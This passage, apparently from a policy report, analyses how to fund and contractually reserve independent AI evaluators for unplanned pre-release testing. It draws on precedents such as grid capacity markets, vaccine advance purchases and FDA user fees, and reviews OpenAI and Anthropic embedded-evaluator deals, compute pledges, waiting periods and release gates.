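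Joskow (2006), in *Competitive Electricity Markets and Investment in New Generating Capacity*, gives figures for PJM, which runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States. Between 1999 and 2004, a new gas-fired plant of this kind would have earned an average of about $29,000 per megawatt a year from energy and related services. It wouldn't have covered its fixed costs, about $70,000 per megawatt a year, in any of the six years.

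PJM, a US grid operator, pays power plants for being available as well as for the electricity they generate. It sets the availability price by auction and penalises plants that fail to deliver. The price can change abruptly, and the main auction price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to about $270 for 2025–26.

Like reserve power plants, testers on standby may not earn enough from occasional urgent work to cover the quiet months. But testers are specialised, whereas a grid operator can measure a megawatt and use it for almost any customer. Electricity customers pay for the reserve through their bills because a blackout would affect them all. Nobody collects money this way from the people an untested AI model might harm.

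### Paying for vaccine factories in advance

During the COVID-19 pandemic, vaccine companies could save months by preparing their factories before trial results came in, but they risked spending the money on a vaccine that didn't work. Governments took on part of this risk by ordering doses in advance and, in some cases, paying for production capacity while the trials were still running.

The gap between 5 and 9 team-weeks has a parallel in COVID-19 vaccine supply. Castillo, Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021), in *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply*, estimated that capacity for another billion vaccine courses a year would be worth $576 to $989 per course to the world. Governments were paying roughly $6 to $40 per course, so manufacturers could expect only a small part of that value.

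Covid-19 vaccine production started quickly. By the end of January 2021, less than two months after the first US authorisation, companies had released 63.7 million doses, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021). But this was about a third of what they had contracted to supply by the end of March.

Some of the reserved capacity failed. In 2020 the US government agreed to pay Emergent BioSolutions about $628 million, mostly to reserve space in its factories. Congressional investigators reported in 2022 that quality failures at the company had led to the destruction of nearly 400 million doses.

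Governments that paid for vaccine manufacturing capacity knew what they wanted the factories to make. The funder of a testing reserve can't specify the product or count units of output, because the reserve has to deal with questions that nobody has asked yet. Training a virologist who understands AI systems also takes longer than expanding a factory, even when money is available. The vaccine payments responded to a single emergency, while a testing reserve would need funding for as long as developers keep releasing models.

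### Fees that pay for drug reviewers

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses to hire reviewers. In return, the agency commits to target times for its decisions. In the 2025 fiscal year, the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.3 million.

The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002). The fees themselves may not have been essential. *Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues, 2003) found that review speed depended more on how much money the FDA had for staff than on where the money came from.

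*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) reported that drugs approved just before an FDA review deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed some of the data. If the finding is right, a better-funded reviewer can still rush as a deadline approaches, and a well-funded testing team could do the same before a launch.

Drug companies have a strong reason to pay these fees because they can't sell a new drug without the agency's approval, but US developers can generally release AI models without anyone's approval. Drug reviewers also mainly assess trials the company has already run, while AI evaluators often have to run the tests themselves. The fees pay for reviews the agency expects to do, so they are a better precedent for funding routine evaluations than for paying evaluators to keep time free.

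### Who could fund a reserve

Developers currently mostly fund their own evaluation. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic said when announcing the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better but doesn't exist yet. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said of evaluators' lack of a viable business model, "To a degree, the problem, as always, is money" (Formosa Deportiva, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026, reposting a CNBC report).

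Developers create the risk and profit from the release, so there is a good case for making them pay. But a developer that pays voluntarily will choose the reserve that suits it, which is 5 team-weeks in the running example. A shortfall charge or a compulsory fee could lead to a larger reserve.

Sharing a reserve across the industry could make it cheaper. Suppose two developers launch at the same time, and each has the unplanned testing needs of the running example, independent of the other's. Two separate reserves would total 18 team-weeks. A shared reserve of interchangeable testers would total about 15.5, because both developers are unlikely to have a large surprise at once. The saving shrinks if the surprises have a common cause, such as a newly discovered jailbreak that works on both models.

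Industry has funded its own inspectors before. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* recounts how more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers, and how it became the first of Germany's TÜV inspection bodies. For AI, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to developers, so that developers couldn't choose their own. An opt-in industry fee would finance the system. Because the fee is optional, the developers least interested in outside testing can stay out and still benefit if the others' testing makes the whole industry look safer.

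A government could pay on behalf of the people at risk. In the running example, the $720,000 standby payment reduces the expected harm to outsiders by $960,000, so taxpayers as a group would gain more than they spend. They might still object to subsidising a company that earns billions. Public money could instead build up evaluators outside the developers. *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025) calls for grants and competitions so that the supply of assessors meets demand in the European Union, and for governments to consider expanding their own testing bodies.

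Charities already fund some evaluators, but this doesn't guarantee independence. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many evaluation groups are closely tied to both the AI industry and charities linked to effective altruism, a movement with strong views on AI risk. Shared funders and former employers make it harder for a small group of donors to serve as the neutral alternative to company money, though they don't prove that anyone's results are biased.

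A compulsory fee on developers, paid to a body that assigns the testers, looks like the best of these options. It would make the companies that create the risk pay without letting them choose their testers. The fee would have to be a fixed annual amount, because a body that charged for each test would earn nothing for keeping testers free.

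## Contracts that reserve outside evaluators

A developer that wants outside testers at short notice can sign a reservation contract with an evaluator without waiting for an industry-wide fund. The developer makes a standby payment to keep a team free and pays a smaller fee whenever it uses the team. Under a simpler arrangement, payment on use, the evaluator earns money only when it works.

### Paying on use or paying to reserve

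Suppose keeping one team-week free for a developer costs an evaluator $60,000 in staff pay and lost business from other clients. Doing the work costs another $40,000, and there is a 30% chance that the developer will need it.

If the developer pays only on use, the evaluator has to recover the cost of all its waiting from the 30% of cases in which it works. It breaks even at a price *P* where:

0.3 × (*P* − 40,000) = 60,000

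This gives a price of $240,000. With a reservation contract, the developer pays $60,000 in advance and another $40,000 if it uses the team.

| Contract | Paid in advance | Paid if used | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment on use | $0 | $240,000 | $72,000 |
| Reservation | $60,000 | $40,000 | $72,000 |

The average cost is the same, but the price a manager faces when deciding whether to order a test differs sixfold. Payment on use makes testing most expensive when a strange result has come in and the launch is near.

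This can also drive the price up further. Suppose half of all surprises are minor and worth $100,000 to the developer to test, and half are serious and worth $500,000. With a reservation, the developer tests both kinds, because each is worth more than the $40,000 fee. Without one, at $240,000 per test, it tests only the serious ones. The evaluator then works in 15% of cases instead of 30%, so it has to charge $440,000 to break even. The developer still gains $9,000 on average at that price, but it would gain $18,000 with a reservation. If testing serious surprises were worth only $400,000, no per-test price would cover the evaluator's costs, while a reservation would still leave the developer slightly better off.

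Payment on use also puts all the risk on the evaluator, which earns nothing 70% of the time. Even with three such clients whose needs were unrelated, it would have about a one-in-three chance of earning nothing from them. A small evaluator will probably take other bookings instead, and then it has no team free.

A reservation contract doesn't make a developer care about harm to outsiders, though. In the running example, each team-week of shortfall costs the developer $200,000. At the fees above, it should stop reserving when:

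chance that the need exceeds *q* = 60,000 / (200,000 − 40,000) = 0.375

The developer reserves 6.25 team-weeks, up from 5, because it pays part of the cost only when it uses the team. But the reserve that is best for everyone together also rises, from 9 team-weeks to about 9.4, so most of the gap between the two remains.

### What the contract would have to cover

The fee for each use should be close to the cost of the work. If the fee is much lower, the developer will spend the reserved time on routine tests, and the evaluator will lose money on every job. If it is much higher, the developer will hesitate to call on the evaluator, as it does under payment on use.

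The evaluator might also sell the same team-week twice. If two developers each have an independent 30% chance of needing it, both will need it only 9% of the time, so the evaluator collects an extra $60,000 and usually isn't caught. The penalty for failing to turn up would have to exceed about $667,000 to make this unprofitable, and a small nonprofit might be unable to pay that much. It may be more realistic to let the evaluator sell the same week twice openly, at a lower price and with an agreed rule about who goes first.

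The developer also has to reserve what evaluators need for testing. UK AISI had testers but couldn't confirm that GPT-5.5's final safeguards worked, because it had no working copy of the right version. A useful contract would therefore commit the developer to supply the right checkpoint, a secure environment and a high enough rate limit within a day or two of a request for testing.

Someone also has to decide when to call in the reserved evaluators, and a developer that fears bad news could pay for them and never use them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that events such as new releases and serious incidents trigger outside reviews, in addition to regular assessments and automated monitoring. It would also let auditors change the scope of their work as issues emerge. A reservation contract could similarly bring in the evaluator automatically when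 a score exceeds an agreed level.

### The terms OpenAI has published

Existing contracts look different. OpenAI acknowledges that good evaluation requires "stable funding", but the terms it described in November 2025 offer outside assessors payment for their work, not for being available. It offers to pay all of them, either directly or by covering the cost of using its models, though some decline. No payment depends on the results.

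Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. OpenAI says it does this to protect confidential information and check facts. The contract excerpts it released let assessors use their work in noncommercial research publications if OpenAI first approves the publications in writing, and the published clause doesn't limit its reasons for refusing.

The excerpts define confidential information broadly enough to include the evaluator's own work, the outputs of any model version OpenAI hasn't released, and the terms of the contract. Pre-release testers often work on a checkpoint that customers never get, so their results could stay confidential even after the launch. An evaluator that OpenAI paid to stay available couldn't mention the arrangement without permission, so outsiders might never learn whether a reserve existed.

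OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's June post on its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, but METR could disclose this condition in a note attached to the post (METR, 2026).

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

Embedded evaluators see more of a developer's systems but accept other restrictions. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a pilot review of its internal monitoring. The broadcaster CNA reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They had escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

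OpenAI received a 61-page report from the pilot, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose its redactions. They said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

The agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire go further in some respects. Apollo's is the best documented. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, examining how models behave in training, tests and internal use.

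OpenAI will give Apollo relevant code, data, training results and access to intermediate checkpoints, but only for agreed claims, models and evaluation periods. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information merely because it makes the company look bad.

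Apollo will publish two reports, which will include a list of questions it couldn't assess. According to Apollo's summary of its rights, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

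In its first assessment, METR can set its own priorities within one large training run, query checkpoints, and read training transcripts and monitoring records. In November, it had only a preliminary agreement for its second assessment, which concerns monitoring. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. Transluce has said that its access isn't comparable to an employee's, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

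Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. She also objected that none of them could read the company's internal Slack messages. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, if an employee outside the approved group contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

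Von Arx argues that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. This help seems especially important for unplanned testing, which may well begin when someone at the company notices something odd. An employee who would mention it to a colleague might keep quiet if a company representative had to join the conversation.

Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. He objected more broadly, writing that embedded auditing works only if auditors get real employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job".

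OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said evaluators can ask to speak to more employees and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. ITPro also reports that OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, with more embedded work to follow.

A sharper dispute followed in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale thought this scope might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called Meinke's account a mischaracterisation.

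It is hard to tell who is right without seeing the contract. Mowshowitz reasonably gives OpenAI credit for voluntarily choosing capable evaluators and concludes that the agreements still fall short of Altman's promise. For anyone drafting a reservation contract, it is more worrying that the two sides disagreed about the agreement's scope within three weeks of announcing it, even though they had named the claims in advance. The scope of unplanned tests would be even harder to define.

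### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic has given one evaluator, METR, much broader rights. By mid-October 2026, six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They may not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague working on the same risks.

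METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories, and METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing what they cover. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR told reporters it would also describe the scope, access and other limits of its work.

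Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. In the lowest, evaluators do narrowly defined investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, which is in that tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information than those in the lowest and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge.

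Anthropic also plans to have Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, evaluate and red-team models and test safeguards. When Anthropic announced the partnership in September, the two companies were still working out many of the details. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions early discussions with several more organisations, including Hugging Face.

As late as 5 October, both developers were seeking strict editorial control over publications, according to people familiar with the talks who spoke to Reuters. Anthropic's position appeared to soften over the next few days. Anthropic told Reuters that this account didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports (The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* carries the Reuters story). In June, however, OpenAI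 had required METR to get such approval. The terms improved after both companies had publicly promised independence, so those promises may have given the evaluators more bargaining power.

Six people is also a small team for a company of Anthropic's size. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the team would spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents while trying to design its own tests. He gave no figures, but the concern is plausible, and a team with more to read than it can manage would have no spare capacity for unexpected work.

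### No guarantee for unplanned tests

None of the published terms guarantees capacity for unplanned testing. OpenAI's contract excerpts cover confidentiality and publication. Apollo's agreement provides staff for four months but limits them to agreed subjects. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Anthropic and Accenture plan to invest in building capacity, but it includes no commitment to leave any of it free. Contract terms can be confidential, so an unpublished agreement could still reserve capacity.

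METR's arrangements come closest to a reserve. At OpenAI, it can redirect its work if something unexpected turns up in the training run it is studying. At Anthropic, its staff are already on site with access to internal systems, so they could start on an urgent question without a new contract, though they would have to drop other work. METR also chooses its own priorities, which is good for its independence but means Anthropic can't rely on the team for an urgent retest.

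### Money, access and independence

Standby payments could threaten an evaluator's independence because the evaluator may come to rely on the steady income. If one developer reserves six of an evaluator's ten teams all year, losing that developer would leave the evaluator without the income to pay those six teams. Its managers therefore have a reason to avoid upsetting the developer shortly before the contract is due for renewal.

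Evaluators paid per use also want repeat business, but the pressure to please a client grows with that client's share of the evaluator's income. A three-year contract that the developer can't cancel would reduce this pressure for the first two years, but by the third both sides would be thinking about renewal. A cap on the share of income from any one developer would work for longer, although an evaluator with only two or three possible clients would find it very hard to comply.

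Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough that it probably doesn't depend on one client's fees. But it helps businesses deploy AI, so it may have other commercial reasons to stay on good terms with a leading developer.

METR avoids the financial problem by refusing payment. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR takes no compensation for this work, though companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have provided access and tokens. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that individuals, charities and public bodies such as UK AISI fund METR. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. If METR keeps some staff free for emergencies,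 its donors are paying for that reserve.

But an unpaid evaluator still needs the developer to give it access. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood said that OpenAI's feedback and redactions had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also said that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. This unusually candid admission shows that refusing money doesn't remove the pressure on evaluators. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

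A contract could reduce this pressure without any fee if the developer committed to a fixed period of access and gave up the right to end it because of unfavourable findings. METR has wanted something like this since its early work with developers. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* recounts that METR called those evaluations informal pilots and asked for "formal arrangements and access commitments".

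Brundage and colleagues propose several protections for auditors in general. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships with developers. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between industry and auditing jobs. The researchers also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could benefit from more demand for auditing, but the proposed rules would also restrict those organisations.

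Disclosure would be the easiest safeguard to adopt for reservation contracts. It would require little, although OpenAI would have to relax the clause that makes contract terms confidential. Disclosure should cover acquisition offers as well as fees. According to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. The hope of an offer that size would give an evaluator a much stronger reason to please a developer than another year of standby payments would.

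Standard terms would help too, because METR, SecureBio and Apollo currently have different rights to publish. Waiting periods are harder to recommend because many of the people who know how to test a frontier model presumably learned at a developer, and keeping them out of evaluation for a year would shrink a workforce that is already too small. A rule that barred them only from assessing their former employer would shrink it less.

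### One pool for several developers

Several developers could jointly pay an outside evaluator for a shared pool of testers, so that no single company provides most of the evaluator's income. A shared pool can need fewer testers than separate contracts would, but the saving shrinks if the developers tend to need testers at the same time.

Suppose four developers have launches in the same month. Each expects to need 5 team-weeks of unplanned testing on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 3, close to that of the running example. Each developer needs a buffer above its average, proportional to this standard deviation. Together, four separate buffers are proportional to 4 × 3 = 12.

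For a pool serving *n* developers, the buffer scales with the standard deviation of their total need:

3 × √(*n* × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*))

*ρ* is the correlation between any two developers' needs. At 0, one developer's need doesn't help predict another's, and at 1, their needs rise and fall together. With four developers, the formula gives 6 when *ρ* is 0 and about 9.5 when *ρ* is 0.5.

If total need follows a bell curve, a buffer of 1.28 standard deviations leaves a 10% chance of running short. Each reserve below is that buffer plus the average need of 20 team-weeks.

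| Arrangement | Buffer scales with | Buffer, in team-weeks | Total reserve, in team-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate reserves | 12 | 15.4 | 35.4 |
| Pool, independent needs | 6 | 7.7 | 27.7 |
| Pool, correlation 0.5 | 9.5 | 12.2 | 32.2 |
| Pool, correlation 1 | 12 | 15.4 | 35.4 |

The pool saves about 22% of the total reserve if developers' needs are independent, but only about 9% if their needs have a correlation of 0.5. Adding developers increases the saving, but at that correlation it can never exceed about 29% of the buffer.

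Companies may well tend to need outside evaluators at the same time, because a serious incident at one can prompt the others to check their own systems. In the summer of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic turned to METR after incidents involving their models.

Pooling saves less capacity when launches cluster, even if developers' needs are independent. If the four developers launched in different months, the same testers could serve each in turn, and the pool would need only about 8.8 team-weeks, enough for one launch. If all four launched in the same month, it would need 27.7 team-weeks. In this example, clustering matters far more than correlation. Developers that share a pool would save the most capacity by spacing out their releases, but rivals have little reason to do so.

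METR's publications suggest that requests to one evaluator can accumulate quickly. Between late September and early November 2026, METR published an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, reviews of two parts of Anthropic's risk report, and the results of the monitoring pilot at OpenAI. In the same period it installed its team at Anthropic, and OpenAI announced its new assessments soon afterwards. Two developers clearly wanted METR at about the same time, although the publication dates don't show when it did the work, and the list doesn't show whether it turned anyone away.

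Sharing evaluators is even harder because developers worry that they could carry confidential information to a rival. One measure under discussion in October would have stopped people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic already keeps its embedded METR team's work separate, even from METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects. It withholds model architecture partly because evaluators may also work for other companies. METR therefore can't simply move an embedded person from Anthropic to OpenAI when OpenAI has an emergency. Under rules like these, an organisation with six testers at each of two companies can't pool all 12 to help one of them.

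The members would also have to agree on who goes first when several request testers at once. If the pool served whoever asked first, developers would ask early, perhaps before they knew whether they needed help. If it served the highest bidder, the richest company would get testers for a minor problem, leaving a smaller company without any for a serious one. An independent manager could rank requests by likely harm, but would need confidential information from every member.

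A shared pool also depends more on developers as a group than on any one of them. If four companies each pay a quarter of the budget, one dissatisfied company can't close the pool by withdrawing its money. All four might still prefer a lenient manager, which is a reason to have someone outside the industry choose the manager.

Pooling probably makes sense for only some testers. People who need months to learn one developer's systems, or who see its most closely guarded secrets, are hard to share. A virologist who scores a model's answers needs much less inside knowledge and could work for several developers under ordinary confidentiality terms.

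## Internal rules and legal minimums for testing

No contract made public so far keeps testers free for unplanned work. A company could instead adopt an internal rule, or a legislature could impose one on every developer. The rule might set aside a fixed share of resources for safety, require a minimum testing period, delay a release until its tests are complete, or require new tests after a change.

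Only a rule that reserves a share of resources for testing supplies testing capacity. The other rules create work for testers, and they lead a company to keep some testers free only if running out of them becomes expensive.

### OpenAI's 20% of compute

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team, which aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this effort.

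That wording based the amount on the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI had secured 100 million chip-hours by then and later had 1 billion, the pledge would still cover 20 million, or 2% of the new total. The pledge also had no yearly schedule, so OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing until 2027 and still technically kept its word.

Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for compute and never given it the promised share.

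At the end of July 2024, Sam Altman restated the commitment as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the company. This new promise omitted the 2023 cut-off, which could make it much larger, but it also covered any work that OpenAI chose to call safety. A company could reach 20% partly by relabelling product work, such as training on human feedback. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published figures that would show whether it kept either promise.

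Even if OpenAI had kept the original pledge, it might have had no spare evaluation capacity, because a research team with a hard problem can use every chip it gets. A share of compute provides a reserve only if the company leaves part of it unassigned and also sets aside people who can use it. The share also scales with the company's size, which may have little to do with the need for testing. A developer that doubles its compute to serve more customers would have to double its safety compute too, even if it released the same number of models.

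Instead of setting a minimum for testing, a rule could cap the share of compute a company may use to make its models more capable. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, the forum writers elifland and romeo (2026) tentatively rate such a cap as good as, or slightly better than, a rule that AI research may use only older models, and would ideally combine the two. Their aim is to slow AI progress. A cap would free chips that testers could use, but the company could also rent them to customers, so a rule meant to create a testing reserve would have to specify where the freed chips should go.

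### Waiting periods

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes one detailed version of a minimum testing period, which would give testers time. Throughout training, the developer would send an outside auditor a hash of each checkpoint it wants to use. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so the developer couldn't later swap in a different version. For a fixed number of days after that, the developer could use the checkpoint only for safety testing.

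A legislature would start the wait at 10 calendar days and might raise it to 90 because some problems with more capable models, such as those involving long tasks, memory or large groups of agents, take time to appear.

The proposal has several limits and exceptions:

- It applies once any checkpoint in a model family is substantially more capable than the last model that completed its wait. Models below a certain level of capability are exempt.
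- The developer may go on training a checkpoint while it waits. Blocking further training would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints. Better training methods would also pile up during the wait, ready for a sudden jump afterwards.
- In an emergency, the auditor may release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, for example if a patched model could stop one that is already doing damage. A public body would then confirm or revoke the decision.

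The proposal doesn't specify the penalty for a developer that wrongly claims its model is exempt, or how long the public body has to review an emergency release. Someone would also have to define "substantially more capable", and measuring that requires testing before the wait begins. If training continues during the wait, someone also has to judge whether results for the submitted checkpoint still apply to its successor.

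The bigger gap for this report is that a developer can obey the rule even if nobody is free to test during the waiting period. Ten calendar days include six to eight working days. If the only cybersecurity team is busy with another release for two weeks, the waiting period ends before the team starts.

In the simple queue described earlier, a job takes one week of work on average. If the team is busy for a share *u* of the time, a new job is finished within *t* weeks with probability 1 − exp(−(1 − *u*)*t*).

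| Team's workload | Done in 10 days | Done in 14 days | Done in 60 days | Done in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept free for this job | 76% | 86% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Busy 50% of the time | 51% | 63% | 99% | over 99% |
| Busy 80% of the time | 25% | 33% | 82% | 92% |
| Busy 90% of the time | 13% | 18% | 58% | 72% |

A team that is busy 80% of the time needs 50 days to do what a free team does in 10. At least in this model, long waits can therefore make up for a missing reserve, but short waits help little when a company's testers are fully booked. In practice, an urgent test would jump the queue and finish sooner, but it would delay another test.

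A fixed wait can even weaken the case for a reserve. If a release needs six team-weeks of unplanned testing, two teams could finish in three weeks and six teams in one. The four extra teams save two weeks if the model may be used as soon as testing ends. With a 60-day wait they save no time, because the model may not be used until day 60 either way. Extra testers help the developer only when testing would otherwise outlast the wait.

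Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The wait is meant to stop each model from immediately speeding up work on the next. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November 2026, recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days for the industry.

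Alignment, security and safety work are exempt, so Anthropic's testers can use the new model from the first day. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work, and that outsiders can't check the dates.

In the same announcement, Anthropic did free people by postponing the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company moved more than 100 employees from capability work to alignment and security. Anthropic says it has found and fixed over 18,000 internal security issues. Postponing a project frees the people who would have worked on it, while a wait after training may not free anyone. But Anthropic gave these employees a large job straight away, so although they added capacity,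 none of it was spare.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how much the proposed wait would slow AI progress, using a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delays the arrival of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by about four months, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days. The delay is modest because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. These estimates come from one forecasting model, and a wait that barely slows research might still give testers enough time to find a dangerous flaw.

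Others disagree about which activities the wait should block. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying only the public release while development and internal use continue. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) likewise calls for earlier evaluations of dangerous capabilities. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) would require a company to have a model in public use for at least 90 days before the model helps build its successor.

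Patel's amendment would add many unpaid testers, since users would try things no red team had thought of. It seems well suited to finding odd behaviour in ordinary work, but not to finding out whether a model helps with biological weapons. The developer would also want to start the 90 days as early as possible, which would put more pressure on pre-release tests.

### Release gates

A release gate keeps a model back until the required tests are complete and the results are acceptable. Unlike a fixed waiting period, it rewards a developer for having testers available. In the running example, when the developer can skip missing tests at a cost of $200,000 per team-week, its best reserve is 5 team-weeks. When a gate makes it wait for those tests at a cost of $400,000 per team-week, its best reserve rises to 7.5 team-weeks.

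The gate has this effect only if the company expects it to be enforced. If managers believe there is a 50% chance that someone will waive the missing tests, a missing team-week costs the company $300,000 on average, and the best reserve falls to about 6.7 team-weeks.

Early safety policies differed in how often they called for testing. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for evaluations at every doubling of effective compute, a measure of training compute that also counts better methods. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for them after a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model. Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework aimed to have them at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. If effective compute grew sixteenfold, the compute rules alone would trigger four rounds of tests at OpenAI, two at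 Anthropic and one at Google DeepMind. All three companies have since revised their policies.

A developer can test the exact model it plans to release, which produces the most relevant results but concentrates the work just before launch. Or it can test an earlier version and require a result far enough below the danger level that a somewhat better successor is probably still safe. This spreads the work out, but if the earlier version scores too close to that level, the developer still has to test the release model just before launch.

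METR found in an early comparison that the three companies' policies covered tests during training, before deployment and afterwards. Managers can use such a schedule to work out how many staff the planned tests need, but not how many to keep free in case of a bad result.

All three companies also left themselves room to respond to competitors. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it publicly acknowledged the change and judged that the overall risk of severe harm wouldn't rise meaningfully. Anthropic's October 2024 policy allowed it to lower its safeguards in a similar case. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Such exceptions are defensible because one company's restraint may achieve little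 if a rival has already released something just as dangerous. But they also make it less certain that a company will hold back a release when its requirements aren't met, which justifies reserving less evaluation capacity.

Companies can also change what a gate requires. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level by the time a model reached the third, which amounted to preparing future tests in advance. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus under third-level protections with only high-level thresholds for the fourth, and without the detailed "warning sign evaluations" it had once promised. Anthropic answered that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. Both accounts can be true, because Anthropic followed its current rules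 after removing the requirement to prepare early.

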